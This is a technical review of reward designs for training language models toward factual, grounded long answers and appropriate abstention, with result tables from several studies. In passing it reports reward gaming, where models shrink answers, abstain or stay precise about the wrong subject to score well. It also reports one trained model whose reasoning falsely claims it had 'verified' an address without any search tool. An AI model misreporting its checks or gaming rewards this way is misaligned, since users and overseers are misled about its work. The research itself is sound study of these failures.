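Supervised training raised precision by 10.9 points but cut detail by more than 25%. DPO brought the gain in precision to 22.8 points but greatly reduced overall quality. The main GRPO model, which was rewarded for precision and relevance, raised precision by 23.1 points and produced 23% more supported claims, and it still won 54.4% of its comparisons with the base model.

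That model has λ = 0, so the reward for detail can't explain its extra detail. The smoothed precision term may partly explain it, since it favours longer answers when precision is equal. It could also explain why rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers here, although theory predicts that it would.

The main GRPO model differs from DPO in both its training method and its use of relevance, which played no part in choosing the DPO pairs. GRPO with precision alone is a closer match to DPO. It won 43.5% of comparisons, about six points more than DPO, and adding the relevance bonus raised the win rate by another eleven points.

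Relevance needs its own reward because a model can be precise and detailed about the wrong subject. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney, saying that details weren't readily available, and listing many correct facts about immigration law. In the table, adding a reward for detail without one for relevance raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the extra claims were often true but general.

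The main model's answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show a more useful change. The base model named a founder, gave an annual number of emergency visits, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left out these claims and added the hospital's address. Its written reasoning included the claim that it had "verified" the address before, although it had no search tool.

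Automatic judges, not people, produced all of this evidence. The final evaluation used the original VeriScore models instead of the ones from training, which reduces the risk of overfitting to one checker. The main model lost on Factory, the test with the hardest questions, winning only 47.1% of comparisons, which the average win rate doesn't show. None of the six tests includes a source document, so the results measure recall of facts from training rather than faithfulness to a source.

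### Changing only the reward

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests the choice of reward. For each of two models, the study changed only the reward and kept the starting point, the 4,000 training prompts and the training settings fixed. Half of the prompts came with a document.

They replaced the general reward for detail with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to that particular question should contain. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list, and a third language model merged the two into at most 25 required and optional points. An answer's coverage score is

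$$C = 0.8\,\frac{\text{required points covered}}{\text{required points}}$$

and once it covers every required point, it can earn up to another 0.2 for optional ones. The grounding score G is all-or-nothing: 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise. The rewards include G alone, C alone, their equal average, and a mixture, 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W, where W is 1 for a win over the base model's answer. Another version adapts Chen and colleagues' reward, with G in place of precision.

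Suppose a short answer is fully supported but covers only two of five required points, while a long one covers all five and beats the base model's answer but contains one unsupported sentence. The grounding reward is 1 for the short answer and 0 for the long one, while the rubric reward is 0.32 and 0.80. The mixture gives them 0.63 and 0.42, so the short answer still scores higher. But if no answer in a GRPO group is fully supported, the grounding reward can't distinguish them, while training on the mixture can still teach the model to cover more.

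These are the results for Qwen3-4B. Grounding is the share of answers with G = 1. Grounding and coverage are each averaged over four tests. The last column is the share of comparisons won against a fixed competitor in creative writing, a task that wasn't part of the training.

| Reward | Grounding | Content coverage | Creative-writing wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.208 |
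| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.108 |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.180 |
| Mixture with relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.292 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.376 |

The grounding reward almost doubled grounding, but cut coverage and halved the wins in creative writing. The rubric reward had the opposite effects. The mixture beat the untrained model on all three measures, though its gain in grounding was modest.

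The averages exaggerate how much the grounding reward reduced coverage. About 70% of the drop comes from closed-book FActScore, where coverage fell from 0.39 to 0.04. It fell to about the same level with every other reward, including the rubric reward, so the drop on that test isn't specific to the grounding reward. The other model family scored only 0.05 there before training, so the untrained Qwen model's 0.39 may have come from different test conditions.

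FACTS Grounding is the more relevant test because it supplies a document. The figures below are averages of the two judges' scores, and each cell lists grounding first, then coverage. The other model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.62 |
| Grounding only | 0.81 / 0.43 | 0.76 / 0.42 |
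| Grounding, detail and relevance | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.32 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.73 |
| Mixture with relevance | 0.58 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.70 |
| Rubric only | 0.25 / 0.85 | 0.29 / 0.86 |

When the model had a document, both rewards that combined grounding with a rubric improved fidelity and coverage in both model families. Compared with the grounding reward alone, adding the rubric did not reduce fidelity in the Llama model, but in Qwen it lowered grounding by about 20 points while increasing coverage. The gap between the two combined rewards is too small to interpret, since each test has only 256 examples and a standard error of around three points.

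Over all four tests, the mixture raised the Llama model's grounding from 0.206 to 0.382 and its coverage from 0.364 to 0.461, but its creative-writing win rate rose only from 0.046 to 0.058. In the paper's main table, this model's results for the grounding-only reward and the reward that adds detail and relevance appear to be swapped, because the averages of the detailed results match the opposite rows. With either reward, the model won only about 2% of creative-writing comparisons.

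The adapted version of Chen and colleagues' reward isn't a fair test of their best model, because Wang and colleagues set both λ and μ to 0.1. Chen and colleagues had already seen the win rate drop below 50% at that setting.

Language models wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, and the judges' ratings often differed. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 3 Flash rated 19% of the rubric-trained Llama model's answers as fully supported, and GPT-OSS-120B rated 39% as fully supported. On open-book FActScore, they gave the untrained Qwen model coverage scores of 0.82 and 0.36. Large differences between rewards, such as 0.81 against 0.25 in grounding, exceed these disagreements, but the exact values are uncertain. The rubric scores also favour models trained on rubrics, because training and testing used the same recipe for writing the checklists.

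### All-or-nothing rewards

In an earlier study, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, relied on all-or-nothing support. An answer earned 1 if the evidence supported every claim, minus up to 0.2 for containing little information and up to 0.2 for bad formatting. There was no KL penalty. On FACTS Grounding, with separate checks on a summary of the model's reasoning, the results were:

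| Model | Fully supported answers | Supported claims, as a share | Claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-7B | 35.0% → 79.4% | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 |

Much of the rise in fully supported answers could come from shorter answers. If Qwen's errors were spread evenly and independently across its claims, and 47.1% of answers with 8.5 claims were fully supported, each claim would have a 91.5% chance of being supported. With the same chance per claim, 69% of answers with 4.2 claims would be fully supported, and that increase is about two thirds of the observed gain. Real errors cluster in some answers, so this is only a rough estimate.

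Roughly three of every four claims Qwen stopped making were supported. Multiplying the last two columns shows that its supported claims fell from about 7.1 per answer to 3.9, while its unsupported ones fell from 1.4 to 0.3.

The penalty for sparse answers was too weak to prevent this. A sparse answer without errors still earned 0.8, while a detailed one with a single error earned at most 0. When a judge instead rewarded answers that were more informative than the base model's, the number of claims barely rose, possibly because the judge marked down the base model's longer answers for their errors. Rewarding the number of claims directly made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods tested. The same group next tried rubrics.

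Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also used an all-or-nothing reward, but with better results for detail. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives it a reward of 1 unless it finds a contradiction. This standard is looser than requiring support, since the claim that Dahlquist played in Silkworm would pass if the pages didn't mention it. The reward therefore discourages contradictions more reliably than unsupported additions.

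An all-or-nothing reward cut Qwen3-8B's share of unsupported claims in two tests of long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. A VeriScore reward, which gives partial credit, lowered it to 40.6%. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general quality. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, the win rate fell from 54.7% to 53.9% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 42.2% with VeriScore.

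The number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong. The contrast with the FACTS Grounding results makes sense because over 80% of Qwen3-4B's claims about a supplied document were supported before training, which left fewer bad claims to drop. A KL penalty may also have helped, since in a test of different weights, 0.001 led to very short answers and 0.003 prevented them.

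Two details of the experiment favour the all-or-nothing reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general test, then used the same tests to show that general ability had survived. The rule doesn't seem to have protected the VeriScore model, which lost 23% on AlpacaEval. The VeriScore reward also lacked the relevance bonus that raised the win rate in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiments.

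The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues found little difference between all-or-nothing and partial credit, though partial credit gave slightly more accurate claims. The results for Qwen3-8B are consistent with this, since the two rewards were close on factual accuracy and differed mainly in general quality, which Wang and colleagues didn't compare. For Qwen3-4B, however, the all-or-nothing reward was clearly more accurate, with 37.7% unsupported claims against 46.9% for partial credit.

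### Checklists of what the model already knows

A checklist can also come from the model itself. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones as the checklist. During training, they rewarded the model for including these claims and for not contradicting them. A small classifier, trained on the same checked claims, scored the truth of everything in the answer.

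The reward is quick to compute because it requires no searching during training. After a one-time preparation of 20 hours, scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore when both ran in parallel.

Li and colleagues varied the weights with Qwen2.5-14B. Recall here compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, and the win rate is against the base model on LongFact:

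| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Half checklist, half truth | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| Truth only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

The truth reward alone raised precision the most but nearly halved recall. Weighting the two rewards equally raised precision by 12 points and slightly improved recall. The very high win rates are less impressive than they look, because the model they were measured against was pretrained but not trained to follow instructions.

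All the tests were closed-book, and the method would need changes for source-based writing. A classifier that has learned which claims are true would rate "Silkworm" as true whether or not the table mentions it. The checklist is easier to adapt, since its facts could come from the source.

### Rewards for abstaining

When a source lacks the answer to a question, the faithful response is to say so. Whether a model learns to do this depends on how much the reward gives for abstaining compared with a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering pays better than abstaining only above a threshold:

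| Reward design | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Answering pays if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

With the reward in the last row, a model that always said "I don't know" would get a perfect score. Only the KL penalty and early stopping keep the model from abstaining every time. In practice, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

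*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why, in GRPO, it matters that the reward for abstaining falls between those for wrong and correct answers. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, a reward of −1 for both gives each an advantage of zero. If abstaining is rewarded with 0 instead, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, so the model learns to abstain. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer has a higher reward than abstaining, so the model can learn to answer instead.

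They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short questions with search results in the prompt. On CRAG:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with rewarding only correct answers, TruthRL lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the wrong answers. The test compares answers with the known truth rather than the search results, so a drop in wrong answers isn't direct evidence of better fidelity to those results.

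The same arithmetic suggests rewarding long answers by adding 1 for each supported claim and subtracting 1 for each unsupported one. A model would then gain, on average, by including any claim that is more likely than not to be supported, whereas factual precision usually improves when the model drops its least certain claim. None of the long-form rewards above works this way. Such a reward would need a separate check on relevance, since the model could still raise its score by adding correct but irrelevant facts about immigration law.

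### The hallucination tax

Rewards that count only correct answers are common in training for mathematics and programming. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how such training affects abstention. They trained four models on competition mathematics with reinforcement learning, then gave them problems that lacked necessary information. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% after. The other three models also became less likely to decline, a loss the researchers call the hallucination tax.

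The threshold table predicts this result. If abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, any guess that could be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining, even for a model that initially abstained.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for responding to them with "I don't know". On the same test, the refusal rate rose to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell by 5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 7 on harder competition problems. The refusal rate for unanswerable factual questions rose from 9% to 99%, although the training used only mathematics. But the experiment included no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused nearly every factual question would have scored just as well. A manual check suggests that about 13% of the unanswerable training problems were faulty.

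Whether a trained model admits it doesn't know an answer may depend on the wording of the prompt. Shi and colleagues told the model in every problem to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. Wang and colleagues (2025) left such an instruction out of half of their training prompts and all of their test prompts, and their model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes long answers less factual. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models with related models that don't reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. These pairs differ in more than one training step, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The comparison also tests memory, and a model could recall facts less accurately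 without becoming less faithful to a document.

### Scores of released models

FACTS Grounding is a public test of how well released models write from a source. The original version, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), gives a model a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Judges first disqualify any response that doesn't fulfil the request, then check whether the document supports everything in each remaining response. The first check stops a model from scoring well with one safe sentence, but a response gets no extra credit for more detail than it needs to pass.

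*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the original test had 1,719 examples and three language-model judges, and that an early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the judges and combined the test with three others. Two of those, Parametric and Search, are in the table below. Parametric tests memory, and Search lets the model use a search tool. The scores date from December 2025, and newer models have appeared since.

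| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

The grounding scores have margins of error of two to three points. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual knowledge and search use but lower on faithfulness to supplied documents, so better factual knowledge doesn't guarantee better fidelity. The judges changed between the early leader's score of 83.6% and the later leader's 74.2%, so the drop isn't evidence of decline.

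Scores from training experiments don't belong in this table either. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues scored 79.4% on the public FACTS Grounding examples, higher than any model here, but the study used a different judge. It also counted a response with no claims as correct, whereas the leaderboard disqualifies responses that don't fulfil the request.

Leaderboards for documents or summaries can't show which training objective worked, even with identical judging, and neither can developers' system cards. Successive models can differ in size, data, architecture and several stages of training at once. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 on grounding, which could reflect a change in the reward, in the training data or in how readily the model adds background knowledge. Attributing the difference to a reward would require two versions of the same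 model that differ only in that reward, and the leaderboard includes no such pair.
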